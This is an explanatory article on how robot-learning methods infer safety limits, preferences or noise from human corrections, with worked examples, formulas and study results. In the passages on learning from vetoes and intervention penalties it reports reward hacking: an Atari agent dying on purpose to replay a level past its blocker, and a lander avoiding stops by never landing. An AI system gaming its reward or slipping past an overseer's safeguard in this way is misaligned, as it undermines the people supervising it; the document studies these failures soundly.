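# When human corrections encode safety limits rather than preferences, habits or noise

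## Corrections and what a learning system infers from them

A correction is any human input that changes what an automated system is doing. People correct robot arms by pushing them, delivery robots by pressing a stop button, and partly automated cars by braking or taking the wheel. These inputs prevent immediate problems. Many robot-learning methods also use them as training data, assuming that a person who steps in knows something about the task that the system hasn't learned yet. Some methods treat a correction as a demonstration of the right action, while others treat it as evidence about what the person values or considers dangerous.

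In a hypothetical case, a robot delivering parcels inside an office building turns into a shortcut beside an open stairwell, and its supervisor, watching from a control room, stops it. The log shows the robot's position, speed and next planned motion, and the time of the stop.

Four different supervisors could have left that log. The first is enforcing a safety limit, a boundary the robot must not cross no matter what it would gain. Here the boundary would enclose the strip of floor from which the robot could tip over the edge. The second has a preference, which a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh. This supervisor likes robots to keep well away from stairwells but would let one through if the detour made an urgent parcel late. The third stops robots at that corner out of habit, regardless of what is at stake, perhaps because an older model used to get stuck there. The fourth pressed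 the wrong button, and the resulting correction is noise, variation that reflects no intention about the task.

The robot should respond differently to each cause. If the stop reflected a safety limit, the robot should keep away from the edge of any open stairwell, even if parcels arrive late. If it reflected a preference, the robot should go round when the detour adds little time. If it was a habit or a slip, the robot has no reason to change its route. A system that learns from the stop but assigns it to the wrong cause commits a misattribution, and the error cannot be detected from the log alone. *OopsieRecover* (2026), a method for repairing robot behaviour from a handful of interventions, addresses the same difficulty, which is that a corrected trajectory does not show which of its properties mattered to the person. It adds a verbal annotation and has a vision-language model propose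 candidate explanations.

Training data commonly mixes corrections made for different reasons. In *ConRFT* (2025), a method for fine-tuning robot arms under human supervision, the operator steps in when the arm is about to collide with something or press too hard, and also when it is merely stuck. Both kinds of correction go into the same buffer of demonstrations.

### Policies, rewards and the forms of correction

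A policy is the rule a system uses to choose an action in each situation. Researchers write it as $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. A reward function gives states and actions a numerical score, which the system tries to maximize over time. A system's learned objective is the reward function, the limits, or both, that it has inferred from human input.

The simplest correction is the emergency stop, a binary signal. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) point out in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* that this signal indicates that some behaviour must not continue, but not what should replace it. In a takeover, the person controls the system for a while before handing it back. With robots, this usually means teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot through an interface, from a distance or close by. Stops and takeovers are both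 called interventions.

A person standing next to a robot arm can push it. The push adds to the force of the motors, so the person and the motors determine the arm's motion together. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, explain that with conventional controllers, the arm yields while the person's hand is on it and returns to its planned path as soon as the person lets go. Someone who dislikes the path therefore has to keep pushing.

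Blended input, the most continuous form of correction, occurs in shared control, where a person and an automatic controller jointly determine the motion. The term "shared control" dates from work on space robots at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s, according to *Shared Control/Autonomy*, a review by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues. Every shared control system needs an arbitration law, a rule for combining the two inputs. Of the 195 papers from 2020 to 2024 in the review, 32 blend the inputs and 12 use traded control, in which person and machine take turns. When inputs are blended, a correction has no clear beginning because the person's hand never leaves the joystick. An analyst has to identify it by comparing what the person commanded with what the controller would have done alone. Shared control also involves no learning by itself. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences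 of Physical Corrections* (2021) notes that it lets a user redirect the robot for the moment but does not change its long-term behaviour.

### When a person acts and what the person does

An intervention carries two signals. One is its timing, the other is the action that the person then takes. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, model the person accordingly as a pair: an intervention rule $g$, which gives the probability that the person intervenes, and a human policy $\pi_h$, which gives the person's action after stepping in. With $\pi_\theta$ for the robot's own policy, $s_t$ for the present state and $\tau$ for the recent history of states and actions, the behaviour of the supervised robot is

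$$\pi'(a \mid s_t, \tau) = g(\tau)\,\pi_h(a \mid \tau) + \bigl(1 - g(\tau)\bigr)\,\pi_\theta(a \mid s_t).$$

The formula mixes probabilities, not commands. Suppose the robot would turn left, the person would turn right, and $g$ is one half. The supervised robot then turns left half the time and right half the time, but never goes straight. A controller that averages the two commands might go straight, so the formula describes stops and takeovers better than it describes shared control.

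The timing of a human's intervention can be a much better signal than the action they take, because noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. The timing shows that the car was doing something wrong, but hard braking is a poor lesson because a good driver would never have got into that position.

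The timing and content of a correction can also have different causes. If the supervisor at the stairwell takes over the robot and drives it round by the long corridor, a safety limit may explain the timing of the takeover, while a preference for quiet corridors may explain the route. If the supervisor only stops the robot, the system has almost nothing except the timing to learn from.

*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) models when a person will step in to correct a robot. A person is more likely to intervene when the robot is moving fast towards a glass jar at the edge of a counter than towards a plastic one, because a collision would do more damage. In the model, the probability of an intervention rises with the gap between the value of the action the person would take and the expected value of what they think the robot is about to do. It falls with a constant $c$, the effort of stepping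 in, so if intervening is laborious, only large errors provoke it. On this account, a person who could have intervened but did not has judged the robot's behaviour good enough.

### The correction as the right action

The oldest of the current readings takes the second signal to mean that whatever the person did was the right thing to do in that state. It grew out of imitation learning, in which a system learns a policy from examples of an expert's behaviour. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, trains the policy to reproduce the expert's actions in the states the expert visited. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains why this goes wrong. A small mistake puts the learner in a state the expert never visited, where it has no examples and errs again. If the learner errs with probability $\epsilon$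 per step on the expert's states, the extra cost over a task of $T$ steps can reach $T^2\epsilon$.

The DAgger algorithm (short for dataset aggregation) collects examples from the states the learner actually visits. The learner runs its current policy, and the expert gives the action they would have taken in each visited state. The algorithm adds these state-action pairs to the dataset and trains the learner again. In early rounds, the expert may also choose some of the actions. Round $i$ then uses the policy $\pi_i = \beta_i \pi^* + (1-\beta_i)\hat{\pi}_i$, where $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy, $\hat{\pi}_i$ is the learner's, and the weight $\beta_i$ shrinks towards zero.

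If a policy errs at rate $\epsilon$ on the states it reaches by itself, its total loss over $T$ steps exceeds the expert's by at most $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert acts from then on. With $T = 100$, $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $u = 1$, the bound is 0.1, compared with 10 for behavioural cloning.

DAgger asks something awkward of a human expert, who has to supply steering commands for a car that may not obey them. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that people steer badly without feedback from the vehicle, and that random switching of control feels to them like lag. In their human-gated variant the person watches, takes over when they see fit and keeps full control until they hand it back. The gate has an explicit definition. The person has in mind a permitted set $\mathcal{P}$ of states that they judge safe,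 and

$$g(x_t) = 1 \text{ if } x_t \notin \mathcal{P}, \qquad g(x_t) = 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The training data include only the actions that the person takes while in control. On a task of weaving between stationary cars, the resulting policies left the road less often and had fewer collisions than policies trained with DAgger or behavioural cloning.

HG-DAgger therefore assumes that a safety limit causes every takeover, but it trains the policy on the steering and speed commands that brought the car back, not on the limit itself. Kelly and colleagues use the moments of takeover to set a threshold on the policy's uncertainty, but only to assess the finished policy. In the stairwell example, if the supervisor drove the robot back from the edge, the method would teach it how to back away. If the supervisor only pressed stop, and the system recorded the stop as an action, the robot would learn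 to stand still beside stairwells.

Some recent robot-learning work assumes that human corrections are good actions. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, label every correction this way when they train robots to fold laundry and make espresso, though they acknowledge that even expert operators cannot guarantee corrections of consistent quality. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) uses HG-DAgger, which makes the same assumption, to prepare a policy for a fleet of up to 96 robots. The assumption caused problems in *ROVE* (2026) on humanoid robots, where operators need time to match their own posture to the machine's. HG-DAgger produced a hesitant policy that performed worse than one trained on demonstrations alone.

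### Other readings

Losey and colleagues treat a push as evidence about a reward function. They suppose that the person scores the motion by

$$r = \theta \cdot \phi(x, u_r, u_h) - \lambda \lVert u_h \rVert^2,$$

where $x$ is the state, $u_r$ and $u_h$ are the inputs of robot and human, $\phi$ is a list of features such as the tilt of a coffee cup or its height above a table, and $\theta$ holds the weight of each feature. The last term is the person's effort. Since pushing is a cost, a push implies that the person expects a better motion to be worth it, and the robot shifts its estimate of $\theta$ in the direction of the push. In a weighted sum of this kind every feature has a price in terms of the others, which suits a preference well.

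*Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (McPherson, Scobee and colleagues, 2018) treats the point where a supervisor intervenes as a noisy measurement of the boundary of what they consider safe. A safe set contains the states from which a system can still avoid harm. The supervisor's idea of this set depends on how nimble they think the robot is. The model predicts that the supervisor will intervene when the robot reaches the edge of the set as they imagine it, whether or not the robot is really in danger.

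Luo and colleagues' system learns only from when a person intervenes, without assuming that the person's action is good. It gives a reward of −1 to the step just before an intervention and 0 to every other step, then learns to minimize the penalties. This works only to the extent that people intervene more when the policy is doing badly. A system trained this way can also avoid penalties without completing its task, as Pronovost and colleagues demonstrate with a simulated lunar lander. If the supervisor stops the craft whenever it descends too fast near the ground, the craft can avoid every stop by never landing.

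Q-OIL, by Teegavarapu and colleagues, adds a bonus, rather than a penalty, to the steps when the person is in control, as a hint that the region is worth exploring. The bonus has less influence as interventions become rare, and the task reward ultimately determines which behavior the robot keeps. The bonus and Luo and colleagues' penalty are compatible because they apply to different steps. Q-OIL estimates future value from the task reward alone, because otherwise the bonus would spread to earlier steps and reinforce the mistakes that led the person to intervene.

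| Reading | What the correction reveals | What follows from the stop at the stairwell | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right action | What to do in this state | Stand still here | Kelly and colleagues |
| Reward | The weights in a trade-off | Distance from stairwells counts for more | Losey and colleagues |
| Boundary | The edge of the supervisor's safe set | The floor beyond this point is off limits | McPherson and colleagues |
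| Penalty | The step before was bad | Turning into the shortcut costs a point | Luo and colleagues |
| Exploration hint | Something worth trying | Try halting here, then see if the task goes better | Teegavarapu and colleagues |

Some methods fit more than one row. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes corrections as evidence about a constraint, but the constraint is on actions. The method estimates how a person would alter each proposed motion, keeps the policy close to that estimate along the dimensions where corrections agree, and allows it to deviate more where they vary. A consistent correction therefore restricts the policy tightly whether it comes from a danger or a well-practiced habit.

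### What the readings assume about people

A method can infer a hidden quantity from corrections only by assuming something about the person making them. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) identify three assumptions in earlier work and test them with 60 participants.

The first assumption is that people correct a robot only when its behaviour departs significantly from the goal of the task. A designer sets a threshold for how far the robot may depart from that goal, sometimes for everybody and sometimes per user or task, and treats each correction as a sign that the robot has crossed it. A supervisor who stops every robot at the same corner, however the robot is behaving, violates this assumption.

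The second assumption is that people can tell accurately whether a correction is necessary. A system can treat each correction as a label for wrong behaviour, and each absence of one as an endorsement, only if this is true. The assumption rules out unnecessary corrections, made when the robot would have succeeded or stayed safe without them, and missed corrections, where the supervisor could have corrected a failure but did not.

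The third assumption is that people aim to improve the robot's performance but give up some precision for corrections that take less physical effort. The effort term in Losey and colleagues' reward function expresses this assumption, and it affects how much a system infers from the size of a push. A small push might mean that the robot was nearly right or that the arm was heavy.

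## Safety limits as a cause of corrections

A supervisor who enforces a safety limit at the stairwell will stop the robot however urgent the parcel is. This person wants the robot to solve a constrained problem,

$$\max_{\pi} R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_t \in S \ \text{ for all } t,$$

where $R(\pi)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ collects, $x_t$ is the state at time $t$ and $S$ is the set of permitted states. The reward has no influence on $S$. It only ranks the policies that stay inside.

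A supervisor with a preference would instead want the robot to maximize a sum such as $R(\pi) - \lambda D(\pi)$, where $D$ counts the passes along the edge and $\lambda$ is the number of points deducted for each. If a pass loses 5 points, a delivery that gains 6 points justifies it. Under the constraint, even a gain of 6,000 points would not justify a pass, so a robot that has learned the limit as a fixed penalty has learned a weaker rule.

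*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) makes the same distinction for systems that learn by trial and error. It calls an action catastrophic if the human overseer would never accept it, even at the start of training. A car that is still learning may drive slowly, which is suboptimal, but it must never hit a pedestrian.

Almost every movement carries some risk, so a workable limit has to allow some probability of harm. It remains a limit as long as the allowed probability doesn't rise with the reward.

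### Three boundaries

Whether a state is safe depends on how the robot is moving as well as where it is. A robot one metre from the stairwell may be able to stop in time at walking pace but not at running pace. The supervisor has to judge this by eye, and may misjudge it or judge it correctly but leave a margin. The actual safety limit, the supervisor's estimate of it and the point at which the supervisor intervenes are therefore three different boundaries, which a simple braking calculation can separate.

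Suppose the robot is heading straight for the edge at speed $v$, with distance $d$ left and brakes that slow it at rate $a$. It needs $v^2/(2a)$ metres to stop, so after the hardest possible braking it has

$$V = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

metres left. The true safe set contains the states where $V \ge 0$. Let the brakes manage 1 m/s², and let the supervisor believe that they manage only half of that. The supervisor also likes to keep 0.3 metres in hand.

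| Boundary | What happens there | Distance from the edge at 1 m/s | Distance at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| True safe set | The robot can only just stop | 0.5 m | 2.0 m |
| Supervisor's own safe set | The supervisor thinks it can only just stop | 1.0 m | 4.0 m |
| The same set shrunk by a margin | The supervisor intervenes | 1.3 m | 4.3 m |

If the robot was going to brake by itself at 0.5 metres, the supervisor didn't need to stop it at 1.3 metres. The correction still came from a safety limit, so being unnecessary is poor evidence that a correction expresses a preference or a habit.

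Errors in the other direction cause missed corrections. A supervisor who thought the brakes were twice as strong as they are, and kept the same margin, would stop a robot moving at 1 m/s at 0.55 metres, which is just in time. At 2 m/s, the same supervisor would wait until 1.3 metres, but the robot needs 2 metres to stop.

The true safe set is hard to identify for humanoid robots. A wheeled robot can usually brake to a halt, but a walking one may fall over if it stops mid-stride. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) defines a "safe-stoppable envelope", the states from which a fixed fallback controller can reliably bring the robot to a stable position, and trains a neural network to recognize it. This safe set depends on the controller, and a better controller would enlarge it. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) also trains the stopping routine,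 along with two estimates of whether a stop is still feasible. The robot stops only if both estimates are favourable, and otherwise goes into a damped fall. The person holding the stop button may not know where the envelope ends, and could make the robot fall by pressing the button at the wrong moment.

### What a limit predicts

A supervisor who intervenes only to enforce a safety limit will leave the robot alone while it is inside the boundary, even if it moves slowly, takes a longer route or steers clumsily. Interventions will cluster near the boundary, with some scatter because people misjudge distances and react late.

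The boundary should also move with anything the supervisor thinks affects the danger. In the table, doubling the speed moves the intervention point from 1.3 to 4.3 metres. A supervisor who learns that the robot has better brakes should intervene closer to the edge, while learning that the parcel is urgent should make no difference.

Interventions at a single speed aren't enough to tell whether a supervisor underestimates the brakes or keeps a generous margin. A supervisor who knew the true braking rate and kept a margin of 0.8 metres would also stop the robot at 1.3 metres when it was moving at 1 m/s. At 2 m/s, though, that supervisor would intervene at 2.8 metres, while one who underestimated the brakes would intervene at 4.3. A system with data only from slow approaches could fit either explanation and then be badly wrong about fast ones.

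Most supervisors who enforce a safety limit also make corrections for other reasons. Someone who enforces a limit at a stairwell may correct jerky steering in the middle of an empty corridor because they dislike it. The limit may still exist, but the location of that correction is no evidence of where the limit is.

### Estimating the supervisor's boundary

McPherson and colleagues turned this account into a procedure for working out a supervisor's boundary from the places where they intervened. The procedure starts from a keep-out set $\mathcal{K}$, the states that the robot must never enter, such as those in which it overlaps an obstacle. A function $l(x)$ is negative inside $\mathcal{K}$ and positive outside it. The robot moves according to $\dot{x} = f(x, u, d)$, where $u$ is the control input and $d$ is a disturbance. The value of a state is then

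$$V(x) = \min_{\tau \in [0,T]} l\bigl(\xi^*(\tau)\bigr),$$

where $\xi^*$ is the path from $x$ on which the controller steers away from $\mathcal{K}$ as well as it can while the disturbance pushes towards it as hard as it can. $V$ is the worst moment on that path. If it is negative, no steering can guarantee that the robot stays out of $\mathcal{K}$. The true safe set is $\Omega = \{x : V(x) \ge 0\}$, and the braking calculation is a special case with no disturbance.

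The supervisor has their own model of how the robot moves, $f_S$, which gives a different value function $V_S$. They mean to intervene when $V_S$ falls to a margin $\mu$. Their judgement is noisy, and McPherson and colleagues represent the noise as a draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The intervention rule for a single judgement is therefore

$$g(x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu - V_S(x)}{\sigma}\right),$$

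where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The supervisor intervenes half the time at the boundary itself, and about 2% of the time when the robot is two standard deviations inside it. The idealized supervisor is also conservative, which means that, noise aside, they step in before the robot leaves the true safe set.

To fit the model, one takes a candidate value function $\hat{V}$ and computes its value at each of the $p$ points where the supervisor intervened. The most likely margin and variance are just the mean and variance of those values:

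$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p} \hat{V}(x_j), \qquad \hat{\sigma}^2 = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p} \bigl(\hat{V}(x_j) - \hat{\mu}\bigr)^2.$$

Substituting these values into the normal density gives a likelihood of $(2\pi\hat{\sigma}^2)^{-p/2}e^{-p/2}$, which is largest when $\hat{\sigma}^2$ is smallest. The procedure therefore picks the candidate function that rates the intervention points as most nearly equal in danger, however much their positions and headings vary. The candidates must be comparable, because otherwise the procedure would automatically pick a function that gave every state almost the same value.

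McPherson and colleagues' candidates were all simulated cars that move at a constant speed of 3 units and differ only in how fast they can turn. The real car could turn at a rate of 1, which gives it a turning radius of 3 units. The best fit for one set of interventions was a rate of 0.75, as if the supervisor thought the car needed a radius of 4.

### Where participants placed the limit

The experiment had three stages. Twelve participants first drove a simulated car for a minute. They then watched it drive towards obstacles and chose when to intervene to avoid a crash, which supplied the data for fitting. Finally, they supervised teams of robots crossing a screen with ten obstacles. Each robot had an 80% chance of detecting an obstacle and avoiding it unaided. Participants had to spot the failures from the robots' movements and remove the obstacle in time.

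The teams differed in when their robots began to swerve. Robots using the standard set swerved at the edge of the true safe set. Those using the learned set swerved at the boundary fitted to the participant, and those using the conservative set swerved as if each obstacle were twice its real size.

The analysis covers 440 interventions by 11 participants in the second stage. In 397 of them (90%), the car was still inside the true safe set and could have avoided the obstacle. The other 43 came after the car had left the set. People generally intervened early, as the model predicts for someone who has a cautious view of the car or keeps a margin.

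| Set that governed the robots | Intervention points inside it | Mean unnecessary interventions per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 397 of 440 | 12.54 |
| Learned | 220 of 440 | 7.31 |
| Conservative | 115 of 440 | 4.68 |

The intervention points predict the ranking in the last column. If robots swerve only at the edge of a set, a supervisor will sometimes mistake a robot still inside the set for one that has failed to detect the obstacle. McPherson and colleagues used the counts in the middle column to predict that unnecessary interventions would fall to 55% of the standard figure with the learned set and 29% with the conservative one. The observed figures were 58% and 37%, and both reductions were statistically significant.

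The learned set, which fits a boundary to each person, had no significant advantage over the conservative set, which stays well clear of every obstacle. The conservative set produced fewer unnecessary interventions on average, and participants did not prefer the learned one. The experiment therefore supports the idea that people intervene around a cautious boundary, but it gives little reason to think that differences in the boundary's shape between people matter.

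The study also gives no evidence that a safety limit causes interventions when people are free to intervene for any reason. It shows where people put a limit after being asked to enforce one. The participants knew that their job was to prevent crashes, and they could correct only approaches to obstacles. McPherson and colleagues also had a rule to exclude anyone whose fitted set was less cautious than the true one, which removes people who would have contradicted the assumption that supervisors are conservative.

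Even within those terms, the limit may reflect more than safety. Five of the eleven fitted sets had a shape unlike either of the fixed ones, which McPherson and colleagues attribute to a preference for gradual, early swerves. If they are right, the boundary labelled safe partly reflects a preference in driving style. The scoring in the last stage also made intervening a trade-off, because a crash lost twice as many points as removing an obstacle. Leaving aside the trips lost to a crash, a participant playing for points should have intervened only when a crash seemed more likely than not.

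### Learning from vetoes

Saunders and colleagues decided in advance what the safety limit was, so they knew the cause of each correction. An overseer watched a program learn to play Atari games and blocked any catastrophic action before it took effect, replacing it with a safe one. A neural network, the "blocker", then learned to imitate the overseer's interventions and took over from the human. Two members of the team acted as overseers for about four and a half hours per game.

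The catastrophes were partly arbitrary. In *Pong*, the catastrophe was moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen, which does no harm in the normal game. In *Space Invaders*, it was shooting the player's own barriers, and in *Road Runner*, it was dying on the first level. A player can avert each of these at the last moment, so the edge of the true safe set lies close to the forbidden event, and the overseer needs no skill at the game to find it.

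The blocker prevented every catastrophe in *Pong* and *Space Invaders*. Programs without a blocker that instead received a large penalty for each catastrophe kept causing some.

*Road Runner* was harder because the program could score more by breaking the limit. If it died at the right moment, it could replay the first level and collect more points than it could on the second. An early blocker stopped the usual version of this trick, but after 16 million frames the program found another, waiting in the top right corner of the screen for the Coyote to kill it. The team then looked through the 20,000 frames of training data, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels and retrained the blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20, but not to zero. So label noise caused some of the original failure, even though the overseers knew exactly which limit they were enforcing.

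Learning limits from vetoes also takes a lot of human time, because a competent system rarely comes near them. In *Pong*, the overseer needed 0.8 seconds per observation and saw a catastrophic action about once in 166 observations, so collecting 120 examples took around four hours. Once the program had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, the rate dropped to about one in 100,000, so collecting the same number of examples would have taken 110 days.

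### Is "good enough" a safety limit?

*Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) proposes a looser standard than danger. It assumes the supervisor considers some region $G$ of states and actions good enough. The supervisor does nothing while the robot stays in $G$, even if they would have acted differently, and takes over to bring it back as soon as it leaves.

The learner gives each action in each state a cost score $Q_\theta(s,a)$ and chooses the action with the lowest score. The score should be at most a threshold $B$ when the supervisor does not intervene, and above $B$ in the period just before a takeover. During the takeover, the supervisor's action should score lower than the alternatives.

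HG-DAgger learns only from the person's actions during takeovers, so a policy can imitate every recovery perfectly and still keep getting into the states that require one. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer et al., 2021) constructs such a case and corrects the flaw by also learning from the times when the person doesn't intervene. In a test on a real one-tenth-scale car learning to turn right, HG-DAgger needed 223 samples of expert driving to stop colliding, fewer than the 311 the paper's method needed. But HG-DAgger steered less smoothly, scoring 0.0217 for jerkiness, while the paper's method scored 0.0135, close to the human driver's 0.0114.

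The region $G$ resembles a safety limit because the supervisor stays silent inside it and intervenes at its edge. In the experiment, however, the supervisor had instructions to intervene over jerky steering as well as to avoid collisions, and Spencer and colleagues call the human standard of "good enough" "very flexible". The supervisor in their data could have taken over because the car was about to hit a wall or because it was wobbling down the middle of an empty hallway.

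The score also allows trade-offs that a limit would forbid. It is a weighted sum of features, including the curvature of the path, the distance to the nearest obstacle and the distance from a reference route, each averaged over the next 15 steps. Smooth steering can therefore make up for passing close to a wall, and safe moments can make up for a dangerous one. If a car's clearance over five steps is 2, 2, 2, 2 and 0 metres, the average is 1.6, while McPherson and colleagues' value function would use the lowest value, 0. Spencer and colleagues chose the right turn as a test partly because cutting through the tip of the corner barely changes the features but is catastrophic for safety.

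"Good enough" is therefore a broader idea than a safety limit. The two are the same if the supervisor cares only about harm and nothing else in the score can make up for it. Otherwise, $G$ is a standard of acceptable performance, and danger is one of several ways to fall below it. The model of Korkmaz and Bıyık has no region like $G$, because the chance of an intervention rises smoothly instead of jumping at an edge. It therefore describes a trade-off more naturally than a limit.

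### Recent methods

Newer work tries to learn safety constraints directly from inputs as slight as a stop or a nudge. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), a person watches a small drone fly and ends any flight that becomes unsafe. The method records the state at each stop and treats a new state as suspect if it is close enough to a recorded one. In the version that also uses safe flights, closeness is judged relative to the new state's distance from safe states.

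The cut-off for "close enough" comes from conformal prediction, a statistical technique that doesn't assume the data follow a particular distribution. If the next state the person would flag comes from the same distribution as the $N$ already flagged, it is equally likely to hold any rank when all $N+1$ are sorted by how far each is from the others. This makes it possible to set a cut-off that catches at least a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of future flagged states on average. With 25 flagged states, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee is 1 in 26.

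This guarantee covers the person's labels, not harm. Feldman and colleagues say that a labeller may stop a flight early and that the learned region will reflect their caution. One team member reviewed 100 simulated flights and flagged 52, for reasons such as passing too close above a table or going through a ladder instead of around it. The resulting region bulged out in front of the obstacles, as expected if it included a margin. When two labellers disagree, Feldman and colleagues suggest keeping a region for each and having the robot avoid both.

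In another of their tests, the drone had to fly through a gate, and the labeller stopped any flight that seemed unlikely to make it. Those 45 stops out of 200 went into the data as unsafe. A drone that misses a gate has failed its task but may not have endangered anything. The mathematics is the same either way, so the method would learn a region of likely failure as readily as a region of danger.

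Preventing crashes also depends on how the controller uses the learned region. In simulations where the computer, not a person, ended each flight at a collision, the original controller crashed in 52% of flights. Constraining it to stay out of the learned region lowered the crash rate only to 32%, because the crashes moved to the corners of the obstacles. Switching to a backup controller, which steered towards earlier safe flights, lowered the rate to 14%.

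Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, learn from directions such as "left" or "right" and ignore how hard the person pushes. The robot plans a motion $\xi$ that keeps its task cost $J(\xi)$ low while satisfying $g_\theta(\xi) \le 0$, where the unknown numbers $\theta$ fix the shape of the person's safe set. Xie and colleagues assume that people correct the robot while it is still inside that set, since correcting a car after a crash is useless, and that they care more about safety as the edge gets closer. A correction $\bar{a}$ should then, on average, satisfy

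$$\langle \bar{a}, -\nabla J \rangle + \frac{\gamma}{-g_\theta}\,\langle \bar{a}, -\nabla g_\theta \rangle \ge 0.$$

The first term measures how much the correction helps the task, and the second how much it helps safety. As the robot nears the boundary, $-g_\theta$ shrinks towards zero and the weight on safety grows without bound. Inside the boundary, the person is assumed to trade safety against progress much as someone with a preference would, but at the boundary safety acts as a limit because no gain in progress is large enough to outweigh it. This person would also make corrections inside the boundary, which makes it harder to tell from the data where the limit begins.

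Each correction rules out the values of $\theta$ that would make it unreasonable. With $r$ unknown numbers, each correction leaves at most a fraction $1 - 1/r$ of the remaining possibilities, so with three unknowns, ten corrections leave less than 2%. In tests that included a robot arm pouring water, people taught the constraint in tens of corrections. If no value of $\theta$ fits, the method reports that the person's limit lies outside the set of constraints it can represent. This check is useful, but a consistent habit could still fit one of the available constraints and be mistaken for a limit.

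These methods differ in where they assume the robot is, relative to the safety limit, when a correction occurs. If the supervisor stops the robot 1.3 metres from the stairwell, McPherson and colleagues would treat that distance as a noisy reading of the limit. Feldman and colleagues would count it as an unsafe state, and Spencer and colleagues would also mark the approach to it as bad. If the supervisor instead nudged the robot aside at the same point, Xie and colleagues would treat 1.3 metres as still safe. Each assumption suits a particular kind of supervisor, and choosing the wrong one shifts the learned limit even when a safety limit did cause the correction.

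Pronovost and colleagues treat avoiding interventions as a constraint on which states and actions a policy may visit, without saying why the interventions happened. An action can be ruled out even if nobody ever intervenes on it, because it leads to states where an intervention has become unavoidable. Safe sets rest on the same reasoning, except that the event to avoid is the robot falling rather than a person stepping in. How many policies satisfy the constraint depends on the supervisor. If the supervisor intervenes only on a single fatal action, many policies remain, most of which may be useless, and Pronovost and colleagues choose among them by staying close to the robot's earlier policy. If the supervisor intervenes whenever the robot departs from the best action, only one policy remains. Both supervisors have imposed a constraint, but only the first has clearly expressed a safety limit.

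## Preferences as a cause of corrections

Suppose the supervisor at the stairwell has a preference, and feels $4/d$ points of discomfort when the robot passes $d$ metres from the edge. The time lost to a detour counts as 1 point against stepping in, and the effort of reaching for the controls counts as another. The supervisor steps in when the discomfort exceeds 2 points, which happens at any distance under 2 metres. If the parcel is urgent and the lost time counts as 7 points, the supervisor steps in only under half a metre.

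On a map of ordinary deliveries, these interventions would have an edge at 2 metres and look just like a safety limit. The two causes can be told apart only when the stakes change. If the parcel becomes urgent, the edge of a preference moves, and a large enough gain removes the objection, while a safety limit stays where it is.

If corrections come from preferences, they should also occur where nothing could go wrong. When people can choose how hard to correct, the size of the correction should grow with the stakes. If each unit of push improves the motion by $b$ points, and a push of size $u$ takes effort worth $\lambda u^2$ points, the best push is $u = b/(2\lambda)$, so doubling $b$ doubles the push. A stop button can't show this difference because every press is the same size.

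### From a push to a weight

In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) imagine a robot arm carrying a coffee mug too high above a table. The mug would break if it slipped, so its owner pushes the arm down. Their method lowers the mug for the rest of the task by changing the weight the robot gives to height. The method uses the reward function described earlier, a weighted sum of features minus the person's effort. Losey and colleagues use the same function in their fuller account.

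To work back from a push to the weights, the robot needs a model of how people choose. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of choosing an option grows exponentially with its reward:

$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta r(c')}}.$$

Here $r(c)$ is the reward that option $c$ leads to, the sum runs over all the options, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks better options. With two options and $\beta = 1$, the person picks the better option 73% of the time if it is better by 1 point, and 95% of the time if it is better by 3. In this model, people rarely pick an option that is much worse than the alternative.

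Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) offer a justification for the formula in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. If we know only that someone's choices come, on average, within some margin of the best available reward, the Boltzmann distribution describes those choices without assuming anything further. A wider margin gives a smaller $\beta$.

Scoring every possible push would take too long while the arm is moving. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore treat a push as a rough sketch of a path. They bend the robot's planned path $\xi_R$ smoothly in the direction of the push, keep its endpoints fixed, and take the result, $\xi_H$, as the path the person wanted. Let $F(\xi)$ be the list of feature totals along a path. After an approximation of the denominator, the log-probability of the correction is $\theta \cdot (F(\xi_H) - F(\xi_R))$ minus an effort term that does not depend on the weights $\theta$.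 The robot looks for weights that make the correction likely without straying far from its present estimate $\hat\theta$, so it maximizes

$$\theta \cdot \bigl(F(\xi_H) - F(\xi_R)\bigr) - \frac{1}{2\alpha}\lVert \theta - \hat\theta \rVert^2,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update

$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}} = \hat\theta + \alpha\bigl(F(\xi_H) - F(\xi_R)\bigr).$$

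Each weight moves by the difference that the correction made to its feature.

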